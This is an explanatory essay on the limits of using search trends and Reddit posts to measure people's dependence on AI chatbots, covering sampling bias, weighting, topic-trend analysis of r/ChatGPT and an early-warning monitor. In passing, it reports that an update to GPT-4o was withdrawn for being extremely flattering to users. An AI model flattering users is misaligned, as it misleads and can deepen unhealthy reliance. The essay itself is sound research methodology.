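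"Addicted to character ai" comes closest to a statement of dependence. Some people who type it may be trying to stop, and failed attempts to stop are one of the markers psychologists look for. Others may be worried about someone else. Researchers could exclude searches that also contain "son" or "daughter", which would remove some worried parents. But that would leave even fewer searches, so Google Trends would report more zeros.

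Researchers can catch some misreadings by checking which other searches Google lists as related to a term. Fang and colleagues did this for "AVG", the Dutch abbreviation for the European Union's data protection law, and found that people more often meant a security software company called AVG. "Gemini" would need a similar check because it is also a star sign. But related searches can't show why someone typed "ai girlfriend", or whether that person would miss the chatbot if it disappeared.

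### Checking searches against other data

According to Hölzl and colleagues, only 35 per cent of the studies they reviewed checked whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to. Two papers from 2026 compare searches about AI with outside data, although neither was designed to measure dependence.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, combined 20 search terms, including "machine learning", "self-driving car" and "ChatGPT", into a monthly index of American interest in AI from 2014 to 2023. They compared it with surveys by the Pew Research Center that asked Americans how much they had heard about AI. The index and the share who had heard "a lot" had a correlation of 0.57, but there were only three survey dates to compare. The standard test for a correlation r based on n points is:

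t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.57 × 1 / 0.82 ≈ 0.69

With three points, a correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of about 0.61. If searches and survey answers were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 61 per cent of the time. A correlation from three points has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the correlation stayed at 0.57, it would take 13 surveys to reach that level.

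Rafe and Das present the comparison as a descriptive check and acknowledge that searches measure attention, not attitudes. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the index measures how much people have heard about AI, and people can hear a lot about AI without using it.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looks for signs of AI use in the complaints that people file when they sue in US federal courts without a lawyer. It flags a complaint as probably AI-assisted if it scores highly on a combination of even sentence lengths, words typical of language models and varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

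From 2023 to 2025, the share of complaints flagged had a correlation of 0.944 with American searches for "AI" over 12 quarters, and 0.936 with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users over 11 quarters. The correlation between searches and user numbers was 0.991. Cohen-Sasson uses these results to support the method of flagging complaints. Other evidence for the method includes a rise from 2.08 to 8.31 per cent in the share of complaints that scored highly on all three features.

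As evidence that searches track the use of AI, the correlations are much weaker than they look. They are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the quarters from lowest to highest. Any two series that rise every quarter put the quarters in the same order and so have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1, whatever they measure. Here is an invented example:

| Quarter | Searches for "AI" (index) | Change | Electric buses in a city | Change |
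|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 32 | +12 | 12 | +2 |
| 3 | 38 | +6 | 18 | +6 |
| 4 | 52 | +14 | 20 | +2 |
| 5 | 58 | +6 | 26 | +6 |
| 6 | 72 | +14 | 28 | +2 |

The Spearman correlation between searches and buses is 1, and the ordinary correlation, which uses values instead of ranks, is 0.97. These high correlations show only that both series were rising. The ordinary correlation between their quarterly changes is −0.98, because searches grew fastest in the quarters when the city added the fewest buses.

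Comparing changes is a harder test because two series can't pass it just by both growing. If searches track AI-assisted complaints, unusually large increases in the two should tend to occur at or near the same time. Twelve quarters give 11 changes in each series, so the correlation between the changes would have to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Cohen-Sasson reports correlations only between levels, which don't show whether the changes are correlated.

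Failing the test wouldn't prove that the two are unrelated. Subtracting one noisy reading from another combines their errors, and if dependence builds slowly, most of the change between quarters may be noise. This is another reason to average several downloads first.

Researchers can also avoid the shared trend by comparing places instead of dates. Cohen-Sasson found that the flagged share ranged across federal appeals court regions from 33.3 per cent in the Tenth Circuit to 14.9 per cent in the Ninth, which includes California. If searches for "AI" track this kind of use, they should make up a larger share of searches in the Tenth Circuit's states than in the Ninth's.

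A stricter comparison exists for public concern about political issues. Hölzl and colleagues describe how the political scientist Jonathan Mellon compared search terms with Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country, after checking the series for trends and seasonal patterns. Carefully chosen terms for immigration, terrorism and the economy tracked the polls, but many others that had seemed plausible did not.

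No published study appears to have validated search volumes against measured dependence on AI. Validation would require repeated surveys with a questionnaire such as the LLM-D12, or one survey large enough to compare regions. Until someone does this, a rise in any of these queries is weak evidence that dependence has risen, and the size of the rise gives almost no information about how many people are dependent.

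### Using searches for timing

Search data is better at showing when people did something than how many did it. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) recounts a case in which American students took Advanced Placement exams, which can earn them college credit, online and without supervision. Researchers found that searches for physics terms closely matched the exam timetable hour by hour, so they could see when students were cheating without knowing how many were.

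A sharp rise in searches for "chatgpt down" could show roughly when users noticed an outage, which would help a researcher decide which hours of forum posts to examine. The researcher would have to download the data quickly, because Google Trends provides hourly figures only for the past week. Moon and Barlev note that later requests for the same dates return daily figures. They also warn that recent data appears in the researcher's own time zone, so someone in Paris studying an outage in California has to convert the times.

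Searches for "ai girlfriend" or "character ai addiction" could help to date waves of publicity, which would make them useful for checking other sources even if they can't measure dependence. Publicity is a likely explanation if forum posts about addiction jump in the same week as searches and a prominent news story, but a less convincing one if the posts keep rising for months while searches stay flat.

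## Sampling bias in platform data

A forum can supply posts from tens of thousands of people, while a questionnaire study of AI dependence may have a few hundred respondents. But forum posters are self-selected, and adding more of them does not make the sample more representative. It only reduces random error, which makes a biased estimate look more precise.

### Why a large sample can be wrong

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how selection and sample size combine. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

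sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity being measured and a variable that is 1 for people who appear in the data and 0 for everyone else. If dependent users are more likely to post, ρ is positive and forum data will overstate dependence. ρ is close to zero when posting is unrelated to dependence.

The quantity f is the share of the population that appears in the data. If f is 1, the data include everyone and the error disappears. The last quantity, σ, is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured, which describes how much people differ on it. For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of people have, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half.

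The identity is exact for any method of data collection, as long as the recorded values are true. It depends on the share of the population observed, while pollsters usually think about the number of people observed. Pollsters can ignore the size of the population because random sampling keeps ρ tiny, around 1/√N for a population of N people. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred. Without random selection, ρ doesn't shrink as the population grows.

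Meng also converts a biased sample into the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate:

equivalent random sample ≈ [f / (1 − f)] × (1 / ρ²)

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. At a rough guess, the polls in the final weeks reached a total of 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but the raw count would suggest 0.06. Meng warns that this overconfidence grows with the size of the dataset.

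### What 89,000 forum posters are worth

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The posts end in November 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so f is about 0.000112, or one user in 9,000. If ρ is 0.005, then:

equivalent random sample ≈ 0.000112 × (1 / 0.005²) = 0.000112 × 40,000 ≈ 4.5

The forum would then be about as informative about the average user as a random sample of four or five people. If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion users and the number of posters stayed the same, the equivalent random sample would shrink to three people.

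The value of 0.005 is an assumption. Nobody can calculate ρ from the posts alone, because the data include no non-posters for comparison. The next table shows the results for other values of ρ if 5 per cent of all users are dependent.

| Assumed ρ | How many times as likely dependent users are to post | Dependent share among posters | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.04 | 5.2% | 11,000 |
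| 0.001 | 1.4 | 7.1% | 112 |
| 0.005 | 3.4 | 15.3% | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 25.6% | 1 |

The forum would be better than most surveys if ρ were 0.0001, but that is hard to believe, because dependent users would have to be only 4 per cent more likely than other users to post about ChatGPT. If they were four times as likely to post, as in the earlier example, ρ would be about 0.006. For a trait that half of users have, a ρ of 0.005 would be a strong assumption, because ρ could not exceed about 0.011 even if nobody without the trait ever posted.

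With a ρ of 0.005, the usual formula would give a dependent share of 15.3 per cent, plus or minus about 0.2 points, when the true share was 5 per cent. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that posts reveal who is dependent. Someone who writes only to report a login problem may be very dependent, but a researcher would probably count that person as not dependent.

### How enormous surveys got vaccination wrong

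COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to measure ρ, because governments counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the CDC's official count.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | How it found people | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
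|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by postal address | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the CDC's official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million answers a week, but its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's figure had some errors too, but even if it was 5 per cent too high or too low, the Facebook survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 percentage points too high in May.

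Bradley and colleagues trace part of the error to education and race. The Facebook survey included too many white people and graduates, who were more likely to be vaccinated, and its organisers did not correct for either. This can't be the full explanation because the Census Bureau corrected for both and its survey was still more than ten percentage points too high. Ipsos took more care over recruitment and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

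A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. The researchers checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports similar errors in Germany, where 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the benchmark and 24 of those 29 were too high.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, repeated the test in India. The Facebook survey there received about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, so each week's responses were only about as accurate as a simple random sample of two people. The median ρ, the correlation between responding to the survey and being vaccinated, was 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the United States.

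These values can't be applied directly to a forum, because the same tendency to respond produces a smaller ρ when a source covers a smaller share of the population. Adjusted for coverage, they correspond to about 0.009 and 0.003 on r/ChatGPT, so 0.005 is within the range of selection seen in real surveys. Writing a post also takes more initiative than answering a survey invitation, which could make the selection stronger.

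### Who ends up in a Reddit sample

Reddit supplies much of the forum data on AI use, and its users differ from the general public. In a 2026 survey of 5,511 American adults, Pew Research Center found that 25 per cent used the site at all.

| Group of US adults | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 30–49 | 35% |
| Aged 50–64 | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| Men | 27% |
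| Women | 23% |
| High school education or less | 12% |
| College graduates | 36% |

Men and women use Reddit at similar rates, but graduates are three times as likely to use it as people who did not go beyond high school. These figures include everyone who ever visits the site. The people who write posts are a smaller group and may differ more from the general population. The survey covers only one country.

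The choice of forum also introduces selection bias. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examines 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. People go to r/ChatbotAddiction because they think they have a problem, so its posts can show what compulsive use feels like but not how common it is. Zhu and colleagues had no information on the posters' age or sex. They suggest that anonymity makes people more candid about distress than in a survey, which is an advantage of forum data.

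On many forums a few accounts write much of the content, so a count of posts mostly measures their habits. This seems to be a minor problem on r/ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found that the average poster there wrote 1.53 posts in three years, the median poster wrote one, and only 32 people wrote more than 50. However, these figures leave out comments, and on a forum for users of a companion app, a few devoted users could write a larger share of the posts. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting accounts instead of posts, although one person can have several accounts.

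### Missing posts and artificial ones

Some posts disappear before researchers see them, either because users regret and delete them or because moderators remove them for breaking a forum's rules, which may cover subjects such as self-harm. Dai and colleagues excluded both deleted and removed posts. To filter out spam, they also dropped posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which would also exclude a lonely person's post if nobody answered it.

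Deletion can create a false trend because old posts have had more time to disappear. Suppose that confessions of dependence always make up 5 per cent of new posts, and that users delete 2 per cent of the surviving confessions each month but only 1 per cent of other posts. A researcher who downloads the whole forum today will find that confessions make up 5 per cent of this month's posts but only 4 per cent of those from two years ago. Dependence will appear to have risen by a quarter. Saving posts soon after they appear avoids this.

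Automated accounts write some posts, and people paste chatbot text into others. Dai and colleagues sorted posts into categories, one of which consists of long, poetic passages that appear to be AI-generated. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could easily misattribute a chatbot's declaration of love to the user.

Removing every AI-written post would exclude some of the people the study is trying to find, because someone who relies on ChatGPT for all their writing will probably use it to write about ChatGPT too. It would be better to label suspected AI-written posts and report the results with and without them. The share of AI-written posts has probably grown over the years, so this comparison matters even more for trends than for levels.

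People also move between forums. Dai and colleagues found that posts about programming became less common on r/ChatGPT, and they mention a move to specialised forums as one possible reason. If people with AI partners left for their own forum, there would be fewer emotional posts on r/ChatGPT even if nobody's attachment had changed. Researchers therefore need to follow several related forums at once and check whether the same accounts reappear.

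Collecting Reddit data has become harder since 2023, when Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API, which programs use to download its data. Reddit also cut off general access to Pushshift, an archive many researchers had relied on. Dai and colleagues had to combine Pushshift data with downloads from the API. A change of source partway through a series can look like a change in behaviour, and this one came within months of ChatGPT's release. Thousands of Reddit forums also closed temporarily in June 2023 in protest at the charges, so a dip in posts that month may have nothing to do with AI.

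### When bias cancels out of a trend

A source that is always 10 points too high still gives the correct change in points, and one that is always twice the true value gives the correct percentage change. The vaccination surveys were much more accurate for changes than for levels. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues found that a week of the American Facebook survey estimated the level of vaccination as accurately as a random sample of 15 people, and the change from one week to the next as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000. The corresponding figures for India were 2 and 1,900.

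Bradley and colleagues nevertheless warn that the same American survey got the trend wrong. Both findings are correct, because the typical error in a weekly change was only 0.7 points, but the errors were mostly in the same direction and added up. Between February and May 2021, the survey's estimate rose by about 56 points while the true rate rose by 46. A survey can therefore get weekly changes roughly right and still be clearly wrong about the trend over several months, and a study of dependence would normally cover years.

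The bias can grow even if nobody changes how they respond. Early in 2021, Americans got vaccinated when they became eligible, but later vaccination was mostly a matter of choice. Bradley and colleagues suggest that people who choose to be vaccinated may also be more likely to answer surveys, which would increase ρ. Seven of the eight earliest German surveys underestimated vaccination, while most of the later ones overestimated it.

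A similar shift could occur as AI use spreads beyond early adopters. Suppose that 10 per cent of users under 30 and 2 per cent of older users are dependent, and that neither figure changes. Users under 30 are five times as likely to post on a forum as older ones. They make up 80 per cent of users at first but 40 per cent three years later, because many older people have joined. The dependent share of all users falls from 8.4 to 5.2 per cent, a drop of 38 per cent. Among posters it falls from 9.6 to 8.2 per cent, a drop of 15 per cent, because most posters are still under 30.

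### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily, so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex. In the example above, weighting the posters by age gives the correct figures, 8.4 and 5.2 per cent, because posters, both under 30 and older, are typical of users in their age group.

Now suppose that within each age group, dependent users are four times as likely to post as others. Weighting by age then gives estimates of 26.1 per cent at the start and 16.8 per cent three years later. Both estimates are about three times too high. The estimated fall of 36 per cent is close to the true 38 per cent, but only because the factor of four stayed the same. Weighting by age corrects for the changing age mix but not for dependent users being more likely to post.

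Age and sex are also often the wrong characteristics to weight by. In India, the organisers weighted the Facebook survey by both, but 74 per cent of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13 per cent of adults in the census. Even after weighting, the sample was 66 per cent male in a population that was 52 per cent male, probably because Facebook took each person's sex from their profile, which often differed from what they told the survey. Reddit posters would need weighting by education at least as much as by sex, because men and women differ little in their use of the site.

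Weighting a sample to match the population can make estimates less reliable. Americans aged 18 to 29 are almost seven times as likely to use Reddit as those aged 65 and over, so each older user would have to count almost seven times as much as a younger one to correct the imbalance. A few unusual older users could then noticeably change the result. Researchers usually can't weight Reddit posts by age, because the site doesn't publish its users' ages, and guessing them from the text introduces new errors.

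A better approach is to adjust for something closely tied to the quantity being measured. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues used official vaccination figures to correct the American Facebook survey's estimates of vaccine hesitancy. After the correction, a week's answers were as accurate as a random sample of about 7,900 people, up from 13. This probably overstates the improvement, because they built the benchmark for hesitancy with the same model. For AI dependence, the obvious variable to adjust for is how often people use an assistant, but Milton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.53 between frequency of use and self-rated dependence. Frequency of use therefore explains about 28 per cent of the variation in self-rated dependence, whereas vaccination explained about 86 per cent of the variation in hesitancy.

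## What forum posts show over time

Forum posts should be better at tracking change than at measuring how many people are dependent, if the bias in the posts stays fairly constant. Dai and colleagues tested this idea on 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, to the end of November 2025. They used a program to find the topics instead of choosing them in advance, then followed each topic's share of posts. They also built an alarm for rising topics and tried it on the old posts.

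### From posts to trends

The researchers first converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two posts about loneliness get similar lists even if they share few words.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a limited set of components called features. It had 128 features and could use only four for any one post. Because those four have to capture most of the post's meaning, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as login problems or romantic relationships with AI.

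To describe each of the network's features, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, some posts in which the feature was strong and others in which it was absent, and asked what distinguished them. They dropped 42 features that were too generic, too rare, or about images, videos and product releases, which left 86. They then used the same model to judge whether each post matched each feature's description, taking the majority of three answers.

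A majority vote removes some random variation, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The researchers also told the model to answer "no" when unsure, so the results probably leave out some ambiguous posts. The topics look fairly solid, because important ones such as therapy still appeared when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with two older techniques.

For each topic, they calculated the share of posts per day, averaged it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only when OpenAI released a major product:

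share(t) = β₀ + γ₁ × max(0, t − τ₁) + … + γ₁₂ × max(0, t − τ₁₂)

τ₁ to τ₁₂ are the dates of twelve releases, β₀ is the starting level, and each γ is the change in slope at one release. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the release and then grows by one each day, so a release affects the line only after its date. The program kept only the releases that noticeably improved the fit.

To check whether a bend depended on a handful of posts, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the posts and refitted the line to each. They called a bend stable if it appeared in at least half of the refits.

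### Therapy and attachment after May 2024

The table gives the share of posts on some of the topics. Where a topic peaked before November 2025, it gives the peak.

| Topic | January 2023 | November 2025 or peak |
|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Attachment to AI or companionship with it | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% |
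| Memory and saved data | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Access, versions and pricing | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Google or Google search | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The emotional topics grew several times over but remained small. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, posts about therapy rose from about one a day to about four.

Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were about both. Among posts about only one of these subjects, 20 per cent of therapy posts told a story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 4.9 per cent of attachment posts. Attachment posts were more likely to complain that ChatGPT had recently got worse (6.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent). Attachment posts are probably the better sign of emotional reliance, because they describe a bond that the person might miss, while someone who talked to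 ChatGPT during a bad week may never need to do so again.

Both lines bend upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. The bend appeared in 79 of the 100 refits for therapy and 63 for attachment. This is decent evidence that the posts began to increase around then, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o was the cause. The line could bend only on a release date, and the nearest alternatives were 10 January and 30 July, so the method would probably have chosen 13 May even if the rise had begun in April or June. ChatGPT's memory feature, which recalls personal details from earlier chats, came out two weeks before GPT-4o and could plausibly have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues call their method a simplified interrupted time series, which compares a measure's path before and after a dated event, and they make no formal causal claim.

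### Why posts can fall while use grows

Programming posts fell by two-thirds while ChatGPT's user base kept growing, though the number of people using it to write code probably did not fall. Dai and colleagues explain the drop through "postworthiness", or what users think is worth posting about. People tend to post about things that are new or that stir strong feelings, and a chatbot writing a working program was new in early 2023 but routine by 2025.

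A topic's share of posts therefore depends on how many people do something and how likely each of them is to write about it:

share of posts = (people who do it × chance that each one posts about it) / all posts

Suppose that 10 million people program with ChatGPT in its first year and one in 10,000 of them posts about it on a forum. That makes 1,000 posts, or 5 per cent of the forum's 20,000 posts. Two years later, 80 million people program with ChatGPT, but only one in 250,000 posts about it. That makes 320 posts, or 1.6 per cent of the same total. Use has grown eightfold while the share of posts has fallen by 68 per cent.

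People have less reason to mention a substitution as it becomes more complete, which is a serious problem for measuring daily-life substitution from forum posts. Mentions of Google fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per cent of posts, more likely because people no longer found the comparison interesting than because fewer of them were replacing web searches with ChatGPT.

Decision delegation is similarly hard to measure from forum posts, because none of the 86 features is about letting ChatGPT make everyday choices. The closest features are medical conditions, which rose from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of posts, and legal and financial advice, which did not rise. People who ask ChatGPT every night what to cook are also unlikely to post about it on a forum.

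Emotional posts could mislead in the opposite direction. They might have increased because more people confided in ChatGPT, because the same number felt more strongly about it, or because earlier posts made the subject less embarrassing. Some may not describe the writer's own use. One of the paper's example posts argues that it is unfair to shame people who use ChatGPT for therapy, an opinion someone could hold without using it that way.

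There are still reasons to think emotional use really grew. The rise started almost a year before the subject got wide publicity, so publicity can't have started it. The mix of subjects also changed within posts of the same kind. Among stories about ChatGPT's positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14 per cent before GPT-4o to 41 per cent afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23 per cent. Among posts with questions about daily or repeated use, personal and emotional disclosures rose from 16 to 28.8 per cent. A general change in how often people post success stories can't fully explain these shifts, though mental health may have become a more interesting subject to post about than productivity.

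### How the alarm works

Dai and colleagues call their monitor PuLSE, short for "Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation". It compares new posts with a topic's past average and raises an alert when there is strong evidence that the topic has grown by more than 5 per cent. PuLSE uses a test that remains valid however long it runs, because an ordinary significance test repeated every day would eventually give a positive result by chance.

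The test keeps a score for each topic, which starts at 1 and changes every day:

new score = old score × [1 + λ × (x − m)]

Here x is the share of that day's posts in which the feature appears, and m is 1.05 times its historical share. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets each day that x will be above m. The size of the bet is set by λ, a number between 0 and 1 based only on earlier days. If the feature's expected share stays at or below m, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score will ever reach 10 is at most 10 per cent. PuLSE raises an alert when the score reaches 10, so the chance of a false alarm has the same limit.

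When PuLSE watches several topics, it divides the 10 per cent among them. With 64 topics, each score has to reach 640.

Protecting against false alarms makes the test slow. If m is 5 per cent and the topic settles at 6.5 per cent of posts, the score grows by only 1.5 per cent a day, even with the largest bet. At that rate, it takes about 155 days to reach 10 and 434 days to reach 640. The wait is shorter if the topic keeps growing.

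A separate test checks whether the current features still describe new posts well. When they don't, PuLSE trains a new set on all the posts so far. When the researchers replayed the old data, this happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The next table shows when various topics would have raised an alert.

| Topic watched | Features trained in | Alert if watching 1 topic | Alert if watching 10 | Alert if watching 64 |
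|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT as a therapist | March 2023 | None | None | None |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 Oct 2024 | 29 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 Dec 2024 | 21 Apr 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness | September 2023 | 1 Feb 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| AI as a therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 Oct 2024 | 14 Nov 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 |

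An alert on 29 October 2024 is therefore the best case, and it requires the April 2024 features and a watchlist of no more than about three topics. Watching all 64 topics delays the alert until mid-December. That is still four months before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an extremely flattering update to GPT-4o after a public outcry. The choice of features matters more than the number of topics. PuLSE happened to retrain a few weeks before GPT-4o came out. With the September 2023 features, the nearest topic was medical and psychological advice, and with ten topics on the watchlist its alert would have arrived in the same month as the outcry.

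The guarantee limits the chance of an alert when a feature's expected share of posts has not grown by more than 5 per cent. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a real rise, and the table shows that a poor feature can miss one completely. The 10 per cent limit also resets whenever someone revises the watchlist, so the risk of a false alarm grows over the years. Finally, the guarantee applies only to shares of posts, which can change even if people's behaviour doesn't. If moderators began removing programming questions, every other topic's share would rise, and an alert about therapy would be statistically correct even if nobody had changed how they used AI assistants.

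### What a test on old posts can prove

The replay shows that the posts contained a detectable signal in late 2024, but it can't establish whether someone running PuLSE then would have recognised its importance. Dai and colleagues already knew that emotional use had become a major issue, and they picked the features closest to therapy by hand. They accept that an alert about gratitude might not have seemed important at the time.

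More than ten ordinary topics, including error messages, memory settings and lost conversations, also rose significantly over the three years. Growth of just over 5 per cent triggers an alert, so an operator monitoring these topics without hindsight would probably have received alerts for many of them too. Those alerts would be statistically valid, but a safety team that receives a dozen alerts about software problems may not look closely at the next one.

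Researchers also have only one success to judge by. To know how reliable a warning signal is, they need to know how often it correctly precedes an important event, how often it gives a false alarm, and how often it misses an event. Google Flu Trends matched 42 weeks of official figures very closely, then missed the first new kind of outbreak that followed.

The comparison with April 2025 also overstates how far ahead of public knowledge an alert in October 2024 would have been. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI's August 2024 report on GPT-4o's risks had a section on emotional reliance, which described users whose language suggested that they were forming a connection with the model. They also cite a *Washington Post* article about AI therapy from 25 October 2024, five days after the earliest possible alert. But evidence was missing on how common such use was and whether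 it was growing. An alert from PuLSE would not have revealed a new issue, but it would have supplied some useful evidence of growth.

A fair test would fix the topics, the threshold and the size of the watchlist in advance, then count every alert. This is now possible because the researchers update their public website daily with new posts.

### Emotional complaints about GPT-5

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts from the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Of these, 1,332 were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. They report that emotional engagement played a part in at least 406 of these complaints, or 30.5 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI classed 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues (the paper's comparison uses 1.8 per cent). They see the gap as some evidence of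 how much this kind of use matters to people.

The 30.5 per cent figure is calculated correctly, but it combines two definitions. Only 164 of the complaints, or 12.3 per cent, had the therapy or attachment labels used in the rest of the study. The researchers found the other 242 by searching the complaints again for themes such as grief and objections to limits on emotional conversation.

The comparison with 1.9 per cent is also uneven, because it sets complaints from an unusual week against all messages in normal use. Dividing 30.5 by 1.9 would suggest a factor of 16. A comparison within the forum is fairer. Over the full three years, 4,815 posts, or 3.5 per cent, carried at least one of the two labels. Emotional posts were about 3.5 times as common among the complaints as on the forum in general. The ratio is probably lower when the complaints are compared with other posts from 2025, when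 both topics were more common than their three-year average.

The researchers' broader point, that message counts can miss what matters to a user, still holds. If someone sends ChatGPT 100 messages a week and two are about their marriage, only 2 per cent of the messages are personal, but those may be the two the person would miss. Complaints can reveal this, but they can't show how many users feel the same way, because people with no attachment to the old model had less reason to post.

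### Forums for people with AI partners or a habit to break

Other researchers study communities where attachment or compulsive use is the main subject. These forums provide many more detailed accounts than r/ChatGPT, but each study's percentages depend largely on how it gathers its posts.

Zhu and colleagues assigned each post from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction to one main theme. They report that 38.57 per cent were about difficulties with self-regulation, a group that includes addiction, relapse and attempts to cope. They collected 2,428 posts, but the counts for their themes add up to 1,185, and the percentage is a share of this smaller number. The percentage also depends on the mix of the two forums. Much of r/AIDangers is about extinction, job losses and deepfakes, so including more of its posts would lower the percentage even if people's use of chatbots stayed the same.

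In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which has more than 27,000 members, people discuss their relationships with AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. It found that 9.5 per cent acknowledged emotional dependency and 71.0 per cent reported no negative effects. But a post about something else may simply not mention harm, and the largest group of posts consisted of pictures of couples. The sample also includes only the top-ranked posts from a community that describes itself as supportive, where a member who regretted the relationship might get fewer votes or not post at all.

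The labels are not very reliable either. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used one language model to sort the posts and a second to check its labels. For questions with several possible answers, such as which harms a post mentioned, the average overlap between the two models' answers was 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1. A figure as precise as 9.5 per cent could change considerably if a different model sorted the posts.

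Teenagers are harder to study because Reddit doesn't show users' ages. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2026), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues searched r/CharacterAI for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", then asked a language model which posts were by someone aged 13 to 17. The model gave almost the same answers in five separate runs, but it agreed less well with a human reader (0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After checking its 497 selections by hand, the researchers kept 318.

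Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched more widely, starting with 895,600 posts from 260 communities. A keyword search reduced these to 9,884, and a language model classified 6,511 of them as likely to be by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95 per cent of the posts it attributed to teenagers were theirs, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. Removing duplicates and very short posts left 5,608, and the researchers drew usable quotations from 3,930 of them.

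| Forums | Posts at the start | Posts analysed | Main reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction | 2,428 | 1,185 in the count of themes | Being in a forum about harm |
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | 1,506 | 1,506 | High ranking in the forum |
| r/CharacterAI | 6,133 keyword matches | 318 | Words about overuse, and signs that the writer was a teenager |
| 260 communities | 895,600 | 3,930 | Words about attachment or overuse, and signs that the writer was a teenager |

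These studies are good evidence of the forms dependence can take, because a few credible accounts are enough to show that something happens. In the study of 260 communities, one teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Some had trouble remembering whether something had happened in real life or in a chat. On r/CharacterAI, teenagers described quitting and going back, skipping classes to use the app, and giving up drawing or writing. Several of these match the markers of dependence psychologists look for.

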